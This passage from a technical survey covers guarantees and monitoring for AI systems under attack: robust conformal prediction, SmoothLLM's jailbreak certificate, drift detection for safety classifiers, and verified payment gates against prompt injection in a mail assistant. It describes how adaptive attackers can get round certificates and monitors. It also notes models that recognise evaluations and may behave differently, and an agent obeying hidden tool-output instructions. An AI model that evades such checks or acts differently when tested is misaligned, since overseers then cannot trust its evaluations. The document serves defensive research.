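| 0.50 | 10 (100%) | 3.7 (99.1%) | 3.7 (97.9%) |
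| 0.75 | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 4.6 (98.9%) |

The sets of ten are useless because they contain every label. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a radius of 0.75, for example, the required share falls to 0.3 percent, and 2,000 copies are too few to show that any label's share is below that. Ordinary conformal prediction still does much worse under attack, and in the same paper its coverage fell to nearly zero at very small radii.

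Two other papers from 2025 avoid running the model thousands of times. One of them, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues), uses networks whose outputs can't change by more than the input does. If the score changes at most 2.5 times as much as the outputs, an attacker who can change the input by up to 0.02 can raise the correct answer's score by at most 0.05. A developer can account for this by raising the ordinary threshold from, say, 0.58 to 0.63, with almost no extra computation. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, with the same limit on the attacker and a 90 percent target, the prediction sets averaged 111 labels and contained the correct label 97.4 percent of the time. An earlier smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels.

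A radius of 0.02 is so small that, on the usual colour scale, an attacker can change only 26 colour values by one step each in an image that may have 150,000.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a single noisy copy of each image and compensates by calibrating for higher coverage. The paper proves that the formula in step 4 also bounds the loss of average coverage. With $\sigma=0.5$, a developer who wants 90 percent coverage must calibrate for 96.3 percent at a radius of 0.25, and for 98.9 percent at a radius of 0.5. The prediction sets were about as large as those from the earlier method with 64 to 128 copies. With a large model, 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds, compared with 71 minutes for 128 copies. However, the guarantee is an average over the noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed.

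All these methods assume that the attacker starts from an input exchangeable with the calibration examples. An attacker who can also choose the starting image will pick one whose correct label barely made it into the prediction set, or was never in it. Hu and Su's attackers chose their questions this way.

In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) instead attack the calibration examples, as Hu and Su did with misleading peers. If attacks in use are as strong as those in calibration, the calibration and test examples are exchangeable again. A developer who doesn't know how strong attacks will be can't guarantee exactly 90 percent coverage, but can keep it within a band such as 87 to 93 percent over a range of strengths. Calibrating with stronger attacks moves this range of strengths upwards without widening it. The theory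 assumes weak attacks that follow the model's gradient, so it doesn't cover every change within a given distance.

### A limit on the worst attack within a distance

A company may prefer to keep its small ordinary sets and find out how much coverage an attacker could destroy. Massena and colleagues show how to calculate this from a fresh sample of $m$ examples that played no part in calibration:

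1. For each example, calculate the highest score that the correct answer could have after any change within distance $r$.
2. Count the examples for which even this score is below the threshold. The attacker cannot remove the correct answer from their sets.
3. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the share of such examples, using an error probability of $\delta/(2m-2)$.

With confidence $1-\delta$, coverage is at least this limit for every attack within the distance. Step 3 reduces the error probability so that the result holds for all distances at once. If 4,500 of 5,000 examples pass step 2 at some distance, coverage under attack at that distance is at least 87 percent, with 99.99 percent confidence.

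This gives an upper limit on the worst-case risk $V$ when the attacker's budget is a distance, which a test with particular attackers cannot do. The original inputs must still be drawn independently from the distribution of inputs in actual use. The fresh sample is also essential. Massena and colleagues found that an earlier guarantee of this kind contained an overfitting-type error, which a later paper had repeated.

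### Distance between two texts

Applying a distance limit to the mail assistant is much harder. A common measure counts the positions at which two strings differ, but one extra letter at the start of a message shifts every later character and can change almost every position. Counting each insertion or deletion as a single edit fixes this, but it doesn't account for paraphrase. "Please pay this invoice into our new account" and "Kindly settle the attached bill using the updated bank details" make the same request but have no words in common. A limit large enough to include both would also include a vast number of unrelated messages.

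These guarantees also assume that the correct answer is the same for every input within the distance, yet changing one digit of an account number can turn a correct payment into a fraudulent one. A developer could instead measure how much texts differ in meaning by comparing another model's numerical representations of them. The guarantee would then depend on how well that model handles paraphrases written to fool it.

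With prompt injection, there may also be no original input against which to measure the attacker's changes. In the resignation-letter example, the attacker wrote the whole email. Massena and colleagues' method also doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it needs a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change as its input changes, and they exclude networks based on attention, the mechanism at the core of these models.

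### SmoothLLM's certificate

Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM in 2023 to defend against jailbreaks by adapting smoothing to text. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each at random, and runs the language model on every copy. If at least half of the responses are harmless, it returns a harmless one.

SmoothLLM's certificate concerns attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. GCG, for example, uses the model's gradients to find a suffix, often a string of nonsense, that makes the model comply. Robey and colleagues had no useful distance limit, so they assumed that the attack always fails once at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. Image smoothing assumes only a limit on the changes an attacker can make, but this assumption also concerns how the attack behaves, which no one can check by inspecting the prompt.

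Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models from 2023, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. As more characters changed, the attack success rate fell roughly exponentially, but it levelled off above zero. They therefore replace the original assumption with a weaker one. When at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $X$ is the number of changed characters that land in the suffix, the probability $u$ that one copy gets a harmless response satisfies

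$$u\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X\ge k],$$

and the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}u^t(1-u)^{N-t}.$$

In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, including a suffix of 100, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. They choose $\varepsilon=0.05$. To find $k$, they fit a curve to the success rate of GCG attacks on Llama 2,

$$\text{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

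which first drops below 5 percent at $k=6$. At least six of the 24 changes land in the suffix with probability 97.8 percent, so $u$ is at least 92.9 percent. With ten copies, the formula puts the chance of stopping the attack at 99.998 percent or more.

That figure is only valid if $\varepsilon$ applies to the specific suffix the attacker sends. The definition requires this, but the fitted curve averages over many attacks. Suppose 5 percent of attacks survive any change of characters and the other 95 percent always fail once six characters have changed. The average success rate is still 5 percent, but voting no longer helps, because all ten copies of a surviving attack succeed. The defence then stops about 95 percent of attacks instead of 99.998 percent, and an attacker who has found a surviving attack succeeds every time.

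Estimating $\varepsilon$ from known attacks therefore brings back the sampling assumption that a certificate was supposed to remove. The estimate applies to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the experiment. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say a developer must refit the curve for each combination of model and attack. They also tested PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request until it sounds acceptable. Its success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value, because a persuasive argument is still persuasive with a few misspellings.

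Their threat model assumes an attacker who can't see the random changes or adjust the suffix to them during a request. But the attacker could still know that SmoothLLM is in use and search beforehand for prompts that still work after most random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra repeat Robey and colleagues' point that changing characters obstructs gradient-based attacks. However, the search attacker that broke many defences in Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests doesn't use gradients.

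The defence also has drawbacks for honest users. With ten copies, it runs the model ten times, and the response comes from an altered copy of the prompt. If SmoothLLM changes a tenth of the characters in an invoice, it corrupts an eight-digit account number in more than half of the copies.

### Letting the system decline

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) puts no limit on the attacker's inputs. Suppose a company trains a mail filter on $n$ labelled messages drawn from a distribution $P$. A new batch of $n$ messages from $P$ then arrives, but an attacker who knows the filter, the training data and the algorithm replaces as many of them as it likes with its own. The filter receives the whole batch, without labels, before it classifies or declines each message.

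The guarantee limits the share of the batch that the filter misclassifies and the share of ordinary messages that it would decline. It can't limit how many of the attacker's messages the filter declines, because declining may be the only safe response to them. If attackers wrote 5 percent of the batch, the filter declines at most 5 percent of the batch plus the limit for ordinary messages.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works with a fixed class of possible rules:

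1. Choose a rule $h$ from the class that labels every training message correctly.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on all the training messages but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, counting only messages not yet declined.
3. If there is one, decline every message on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to classify the rest.

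Each round declines more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The proof that few errors remain depends on the true rule being in the class. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training messages, since both label them correctly. If $h$ were wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it there, and step 2 would have found a rule to use. The algorithm never declines a training message, and ordinary messages come from the same distribution, so it rarely declines those either.

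With confidence $1-\delta$, both error rates are at most

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

whatever the attacker sends. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For $d=10$ at 95 percent confidence, the limit is 17 percent with 10,000 messages and 2 percent with a million. Without an attacker, the error would shrink roughly like $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this slower rate, and that both the labelled sample and the batch must be large.

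### Why the filter has to see the batch

A filter that decided in advance which messages to decline would have no defence against an attacker who repeats one successful message a thousand times, because that message may look ordinary. But the thousand copies form a cluster in the batch, and Rejectron declines them if another rule fits the training data equally well but labels them differently.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. Suppose a message is an attack exactly when some measurement of it lies in an unknown interval, and all the training messages are harmless. The interval must then lie in a gap between training messages. If the filter declines to label messages in any gap that contains more than ten messages from the batch, and labels everything else harmless, it makes at most ten errors.

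As a proof of concept, they trained classifiers on handwritten lower-case letters. In one experiment, they filled much of the test set with repeated copies of letters that the classifier had misread. In another, they mixed in capital letters. A variant of the algorithm that uses no labels achieved high accuracy, and most of the inputs it declined to classify were the repeated errors or the capitals.

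### What the attacker can still do

A 2 percent error limit is a poor guarantee for payments. In a batch of a million messages, it allows up to 20,000 wrong decisions, and a criminal may need only one. The attacker can also send large numbers of strange messages that the filter declines to classify, leaving the company to review them by hand or ignore them. Waiting for a batch delays every decision, although Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a daily check can still be useful afterward.

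The guarantee also requires that the training labels be correct and that the same rule determine the right answer in training and in use. It still holds if an attacker adds correctly labeled training examples. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of $\eta$ in both settings, no algorithm can guarantee a total rate of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. When $\eta$ is 1 percent, this limit is something like 10 percent.

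The class of classifiers must also be small. Linear classifiers on 4,096 of a language model's internal activations have a VC dimension of 4,097. For this class, reducing $\varepsilon^*$ to 5 percent would take about 90 million labelled messages and as many unlabelled ones, and the true boundary between attacks and legitimate mail would have to be exactly linear.

Honest senders can also lose out. If the company opens an office abroad, the filter may decline most of that office's mail because the training data contained nothing like it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where uneven rejections would harm people, and recommend collecting more diverse training data instead.

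Step 2 can also take too long to compute, because finding the rule that best fits conflicting labels is computationally hard even for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues' later algorithms avoid this problem for some classes, but an attacker could disrupt the company by sending enough strange messages to make the algorithms reject the entire batch, including the honest mail.

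## Checking the assumptions after release

Guarantees that hold for every input an attacker can send are rare and take a lot of resources to produce, so most systems still depend on new inputs resembling the calibration examples. A company can test that assumption while the system runs. If the test raises an alarm, the company has a reason to restrict the system before relying on an invalid limit for long.

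### Betting against exchangeability

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a test that works like a gambler betting that the data have changed. A simple version for the mail filter has four steps:

1. Once someone has established the correct label of a new message, calculate its score, which is high when that label fits the message badly.
2. Calculate $p$, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, breaking ties at random.
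3. Multiply the gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, by $1.5-p$. A surprising message with $p=0.03$ raises wealth by 47 percent, and an unsurprising one with $p=0.9$ lowers it by 40 percent.
4. Sound the alarm if wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

If the messages are exchangeable, each $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier values were. The average of $1.5-p$ is then 1, so the bet is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1.

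Ville's inequality limits how often a fair game produces a fortune. Suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as wealth reaches 100. Expected wealth is still 1 at every later time, and wealth is never negative, so the probability of having reached 100 is at most 1 percent. In general, if $M_t$ is the wealth after $t$ messages,

$$\Pr[\text{there is a } t \text{ with } M_t\ge 1/\alpha]\ \le\ \alpha .$$

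The limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to the whole life of the system. By contrast, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level, repeated on fresh data every week for a year, would have a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

Expected wealth stays at 1 only because wealth grows very large in a few lucky runs. In a typical run, it shrinks by about 4 percent per message and is near 0.01 after 100 messages. Suppose a change then makes every new score fall in the upper half of the earlier ones, so that wealth grows by about 24 percent per message. Reaching 100 would take about 43 messages from 0.01, compared with about 21 from 1.

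To catch late changes sooner, Vovk and colleagues recommend comparing current wealth with its lowest earlier value (CUSUM) or adding up the ratios of current wealth to each earlier value. Both methods weaken the guarantee. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 messages, or ten days for a company that checks 1,000 messages a day.

### Choosing a score to monitor

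How quickly the test detects a shift depends heavily on the score. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red wines. With one type of model, the test took a median of 156 wines to detect the switch when the score was the signed prediction error, and 720 when the score ignored the sign. It took 29 when the score measured only how far each wine was from the nearest training example.

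That last score requires no labels, but it also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a survey of medical spending, where a change in the mix of people raised coverage above its target. The ordinary betting test still raised an alarm, even though its score used labels. The paper's version raised no alarm here, because it re-estimates the weights of weighted conformal prediction as data arrive and bets only against changes the weights don't account for.

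When the researchers changed the correct answers instead, both betting tests raised an alarm after an average of 115 to 192 observations, depending on the data. A method that tracked the rate of coverage errors directly needed 475 to 813 observations under the same 1 percent limit on false alarms.

The first four versions of *WATCH* left out an assumption that its main theorem needs, which is that each new example may depend on which examples came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have since added the assumption and a three-observation counterexample that shows why the original theorem was wrong. They say their experiments are unaffected.

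### Failures that the test misses

One fraudulent payment can cost a company a great deal, but it hardly affects the test. Even a message with $p = 0$ raises wealth by only half, so going from 1 to 100 takes at least 12 such messages in a row. When these extreme messages are mixed with ordinary ones, wealth tends to shrink unless more than about 10 percent are extreme.

A steeper bet reacts faster. One that multiplies wealth by $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$ increases it 38-fold when $p$ is one in a thousand. But this bet typically loses 40 percent of the gambler's wealth on each ordinary message, so the gambler may have almost nothing left when a rare attack arrives.

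The test also misses any change that does not affect the monitored score. For example, a new company policy that reverses the correct label for some messages would not affect a score based only on the inputs, and attacks that the filter rates the same as ordinary mail would not affect a score based on the filter's output. Because the test detects only change, it will also not flag a system that has failed at the same high rate since its first day.

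A monitor can also raise false alarms because its own data violate the exchangeability assumption. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast 96 steps ahead. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 outcomes that determine their errors, so the errors are strongly related even when nothing has changed. In simulations with independent outcomes for each forecast, the betting test raised false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, in line with its 5 percent limit. With overlapping outcomes, it raised them in 58 or 59. A company that monitored a running average of its filter's last 96 errors would have the same problem. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulations, but it means waiting much longer for evidence.

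Han and colleagues found a different problem in models that keep learning after release. The updated model adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors returned to normal, so they no longer revealed the change. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. When feedback arrived with realistic delays, the updated model also forecast worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons.

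### Monitoring safety classifiers without labels

The correct label for a suspicious prompt may take weeks to arrive or never arrive. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) therefore monitors only the classifiers' scores. An alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and goes off when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. Leong set this threshold using 50 streams without a shift.

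Leong tested four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, on five types of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as rephrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 694 of 800 trials (86.8 percent), the alarm sounded after the shift and stayed quiet on a matching stream with no shift. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

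The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and used artificial shifts. The stream changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the experiment shows that the alarm detects a change in the mix of prompts, but not that it detects a loss of accuracy. In one type of shift, the software cut long texts short, which removed the harmful part from two-thirds of them. The alarm still went off because the harmless text around that part was also new.

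False alarms occurred in 2.0 to 9.5 percent of the streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. These rates may be too low, because some of the same prompts were also used to set the thresholds. They also apply only to streams of 500 prompts, because this alarm has no guarantee like Ville's. If stretches of 500 prompts were independent, even a 2 percent rate would mean a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 prompts. In a separate test, Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included conversation, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent.

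After an alarm, Leong's system applies weighted conformal prediction with estimated likelihood ratios. This restored coverage for only one of the four classifiers. The table shows the results for rephrased harmful prompts, with a coverage target of 90 percent.

| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After the shift | With estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
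| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

To estimate the ratios, the system trains a second classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones, using between 768 and 4,096 internal activations per prompt. With only a few hundred prompts, this classifier could separate the two groups perfectly for the three models that failed. All 300 calibration prompts were therefore classified as unlike the new ones and received the lowest permitted weight, and because the weights were equal, they made no correction. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, doesn't detect this failure because equal weights give it the highest possible value, 300 out of 300.

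Compressing the activations to 32 numbers before estimating the ratios raised Llama Guard's coverage on known jailbreaks from 55.5 to 88.5 percent, and ShieldGemma's from 69 to 89.5 percent. Leong did not check whether this also works for the other shifts. Theory gives no reason to expect it to, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite for every new prompt, so even perfect weights would provide no guarantee.

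### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating the shift at all. Their method enlarges the prediction sets after each miss and shrinks them slightly after each success. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate the method uses to set the threshold at step $t$. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at that step misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then

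$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the method reacts. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

The guarantee follows from simple accounting:

1. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method includes every possible answer, so it cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ must rise. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the set is empty, so the method must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.
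2. The total change in $\alpha_t$ over $T$ steps is $\gamma$ times the difference between the target number of misses, $T\alpha$, and the actual number.
3. Step 1 limits this total change to $\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma$, so

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\ \le\ \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.005$, a starting value of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is $0.905/50$, or 1.8 percentage points, so between 8.2 and 11.8 percent of the sets will miss the correct answer. The proof doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one from an attacker who watches $\alpha_t$ and chooses each message in response.

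After 1,000 steps the bound is still 18 points. A larger $\gamma$ tightens it, and with $\gamma=0.05$ it is 0.2 points after 10,000 steps. But three misses in a row would then take $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to below zero, and the filter would return every label until its next success.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They show four stocks for which conformal prediction with a fixed $\alpha$ clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over each two-year period stayed about as close to 90 percent as it would if each day's prediction set independently had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

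With market data, the correct answer is known the next day, but a mail filter would need someone to label every message. Barber and Tibshirani also call the guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it applies only to the average over the stream. If attacks are rare, a filter could meet the target and still be wrong about every attack, as it could with ordinary coverage.

### Recalibrating without feedback

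*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does not need a label for every answer. For each input, the algorithm either returns a prediction set or gets the correct answer from an expert, but never both, so it gets no feedback on whether the sets it returns contain the correct answer.

The algorithm asks at random, on a share $T^{-1/3}$ of $T$ rounds. One correct answer shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that input, since anyone can calculate which thresholds would have included it. The algorithm scales up these results to stand for the rounds on which it didn't ask, and then favours the thresholds that would have worked best. If it has $m$ candidate thresholds, its expected coverage is at least

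$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln m}+1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where the developer chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A higher $\beta$ gives more coverage and larger sets.

With 32 thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm uses about 464 labels instead of 10,000, but coverage can fall 22 percentage points short of $\beta$. Limiting the shortfall to 5 points takes about 840,000 rounds and 8,900 labels. Both shortfalls count each label request as a miss, so coverage among the sets that the algorithm returns is somewhat higher.

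The guarantee also assumes that the whole stream is fixed in advance. Whoever chooses it may know the classifier and the algorithm, but can't react to what the algorithm does. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who revises each message after seeing whether the last one worked, although adaptive conformal inference does.

Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithm on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 79 percent on plain prompts and 59 percent on prompts that people or programs had rewritten to disguise harmful requests. On the rewritten prompts, with $\beta=0.75$ and 64 thresholds, the sets had 72 percent coverage and contained three of the 14 categories on average. Adaptive conformal inference gave smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest considering that that method received every label and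 the new algorithm received about one in twenty.

### When the assessment has ended

All these methods keep collecting data, whereas a certificate usually rests on a test that has ended. Suppose two assistants behave identically during a 30-day assessment. On day 31, the developer of one installs an update that makes it pay a tenth of fraudulent invoices. Both assistants had the same probability of passing, and no analysis of the first 30 days can tell them apart. Singh (2026) proves more generally, in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, that a completed assessment, however strict, cannot bound failures from later changes in behaviour, whereas continued observation can help. Research on evaluation awareness, such as Needham and colleagues (2025), which Singh cites, suggests that some models can recognise when they are being tested, so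 a model's behaviour may also change without an update.

### Logs, labels and expiry dates

A company that wants to check a guarantee later needs to decide before release what to record. For the mail assistant, a useful log would include:

- each message and the action that the assistant took
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its safeguards
- the scores of the original, frozen filter, even if an updated filter makes the decisions
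- each correct label, with the date it arrived and the reason someone checked that message.

Labelling only suspicious messages gives a biased estimate and cannot reveal attacks that the filter confidently calls harmless. Some of the labelling budget should therefore go to messages picked at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, against the worst possible stream, no cleverer way of choosing which labels to request can improve on their guarantee for random requests.

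Monitoring can need fewer randomly sampled true labels when a second model labels every message. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that combines a small set of true labels with many synthetic ones, using the true labels to measure the error in the synthetic ones. It raises an alarm when the failure rate has clearly risen by more than a stated tolerance. If the assistant fails on 5 percent of messages and the second model mislabels 2 percent, estimating the failure rate to a given precision takes fewer than half as many true labels as random labelling alone, provided messages without true labels are plentiful.

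Labelling a random sample of messages still provides little information about attacks. If one message in a thousand is an attack, a random sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing none. Keeping a limit on the attack success rate up to date therefore requires fresh attacks from testers who know the current defence.

A certificate should lapse when the company changes the model or its instructions, safeguards or available actions, because the system in use is then no longer the one that was tested. It should also lapse when a monitor raises an alarm, at least until someone finds the cause. The company needs a safe response ready, such as having a person approve every payment. Han and colleagues tried several automatic responses to alarms and found that some acted too often on clean data and others failed when the feedback stayed corrupted.

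A monitor can miss rare attacks entirely, so the company should not renew the certificate just because the monitor has raised no alarms. It should also set an expiry date, which requires an assumption about how fast inputs change. Suppose it assumes the total variation distance from the test distribution grows by at most 0.1 percentage points a week. The limit of 0.99 percent from 300 clean trials then rises by the same amount each week, and a company that tolerates 3 percent has to retest after 20 weeks. If attackers start using a new tool, the distance could grow by more than 0.1 points in a day.

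## Stating the claim and comparing it with a formal proof

A written claim should include other conditions besides an expiry date. A buyer who reads "attack success rate below 1%" cannot tell which attacker the tester used, how many attempts the attacker had, or what would make the figure out of date. A complete claim for the mail assistant fits on half a page.

### The claim in full

Suppose that, instead of sending a fixed list of 300 messages, the tester runs 300 trials with an attack program that adapts to the assistant's responses. The claim could then read:

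> This claim covers version 4.2 of the mail assistant, with the model, instructions, filter and payment tool recorded under that number. An attack succeeds if the assistant submits a payment that its user did not request, even if a person later stops it. The attacker is version 2 of our attack program, which has information about how the defences work but no access to the model's internal values. In each trial it works on one scenario, such as a supplier's unpaid invoice, and may send up to 50 messages, observing what the assistant does after each one. It keeps nothing from earlier trials. We fixed the number of trials at 300 in advance and ran them from 1 to 14 September 2026, drawing a scenario for each independently at random from our catalogue of 2,000. No trial succeeded. With 95 percent confidence, this attacker succeeds in at most 0.99 percent of trials on scenarios drawn this way.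 In use, the limit for this attacker is 3 percent of trials, provided that the mix of scenarios is within a total variation distance of 2 percentage points of the catalogue. The claim lapses on 1 February 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the assistant, its defences or the actions it can take, if monitoring raises an alarm, or if we learn of an attacker that does better with the same budget.

The tester picked the scenarios with a random-number generator and reset everything between trials, so the trials are independent draws from one distribution. The limit of 0.99 percent applies to the catalogue as it stands, so it holds even if many of the 2,000 scenarios resemble one another. Because of the resets, the claim does not cover real attackers, who remember what worked last time.

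The 3 percent limit and the expiry date have weaker support because they depend on the assumed drift of at most 0.1 points a week, and the 300 trials provide no evidence for that rate.

Writing out the claim also makes it easier to see how an attacker could get around it. A limit of 0.99 percent allows the program to succeed every time in 19 of the 2,000 scenarios. If a criminal finds one of these and uses only that one, the mix of scenarios differs from the catalogue's by almost 100 percentage points, so the 3 percent limit no longer applies.

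### What "below 1%" leaves open

The short version could describe much weaker results. If 2 of 300 attacks succeed, the observed rate is 0.67 percent, which is below 1 percent, but the 95 percent upper limit is about 2.1 percent. The rate could also be per message, and at 0.9 percent per message, an attacker who can send 50 messages would succeed 36 percent of the time if attempts were independent. The full claim limits the attacker's chance of success over all 50 messages to 0.99 percent.

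A buyer comparing two products is likely to compare such figures directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often do not support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Many of these conclusions rest on comparing unlike quantities or on measurements that do not capture what they are supposed to.

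Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, objects to the whole practice of testing security by attack. Such testing can catch bugs and mistaken assumptions, but it provides no bound because it assumes the tester is the best attacker. The full claim partly addresses this objection by specifying the only attacker to which its bound applies.

### A proof about the payment tool

The company could also put a small program, or gate, in front of the payment tool and make it refuse any recipient who is not on an approved list. Let $L$ be the list and $c_1,\dots,c_t$ any sequence of requests from the assistant. The claim to prove is

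$$\text{for every } c_1,\dots,c_t \text{ and every } i\le t:\quad \text{paid}(c_i)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{recipient}(c_i)\in L .$$

If the list never changes, the proof is short. The gate contains one instruction that forwards a request, and the program reaches it only after finding the recipient on the list. If staff can add recipients while the system runs, the proof needs induction. The property "staff approved every recipient on the list" holds at the start, and each step the gate permits (a payment, an approval or a removal) preserves it, so it holds after any number of steps.

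*Tether* (2026) applies this method to more complicated policies, using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. A language model tries to prove that the policy has the required properties over request sequences of any length, or to find a sequence that violates them. Lean rejects the proof if it contains a mistake, but does not check whether the company chose the right properties.

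Such gates have worked in experiments. In an example from *LEANGUARD* (2026), a shop's agent follows an instruction hidden in a tool's output and charges a customer's price difference to the attacker's gift card. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents without the gate made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it made none. Their success at the tasks did not change significantly when the gate gave them feedback. Unlike the zero in 300 trials, this zero follows from the proof for every call that goes through the gate, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the calls do go through it.

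The gate blocks attacks without making the model any harder to fool. *NOMOS* (2026) counted how often agents tried to make a call with the attacker's account. Agents did try, and the gate refused every such call, so the attack success rate of zero came entirely from blocking. Each gate decision took about 3 microseconds.

The proof about the mail assistant rests on three main assumptions:

- The list is right, meaning that every account on it belongs to someone the company intends to pay.
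- The code runs as modelled, so the compiler, operating system and hardware behave as the proof describes.
- No other route to payment exists, such as a browser in which the assistant is logged in to the bank.

Projects that build verified gates publish similar lists. *Agenra* (2026) has a core verified in Lean, but it still relies on the code that carries calls to that core, the descriptions of where data came from, the behaviour of outside tools, and human reviewers. The gate checks that an approval exists and is unused, but not that the reviewer was right to give it. *GraphFlow* (2026), a system for building verified workflows, describes its guarantees as correctness relative to stated semantics and assumptions, and treats all AI and human decisions as assumptions.

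Summaries of the field sometimes omit this condition. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes verified properties as holding "under all possible conditions", although it also states that verification cannot remove every risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses better wording: "100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

### The two claims side by side

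| | Statistical claim | Formal claim |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One attacker's trials, averaged over scenarios drawn from the catalogue | Every sequence of requests that reaches the gate |
| What it limits | Any payment the user did not request | Only payments to unlisted recipients |
| What it assumes | The attacker and the mix of scenarios in use resemble those in the test, and the system has not changed | The list is right, the code runs as modelled, and no other route exists |
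| Who can make an assumption false | Anyone who can send the assistant a message | Someone who can change the list, the code or the assistant's permissions |
| Whether the company can check | Partly: it can compare scenarios, but cannot sample future attackers | Mostly: it can audit the list, the installed code and every login that allows payments |
| How failure shows | As a rise in successes, which is hard to see without knowing the number of attempts | As a single payment to an unlisted recipient |

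The formal claim covers every input but only one kind of failure. An invoice with hidden instructions could still make the assistant pay an approved supplier twice, or pay $90,000 instead of $9,000, and the gate would not block either error. The statistical claim covers these cases because it counts every payment the user did not request as a failure.

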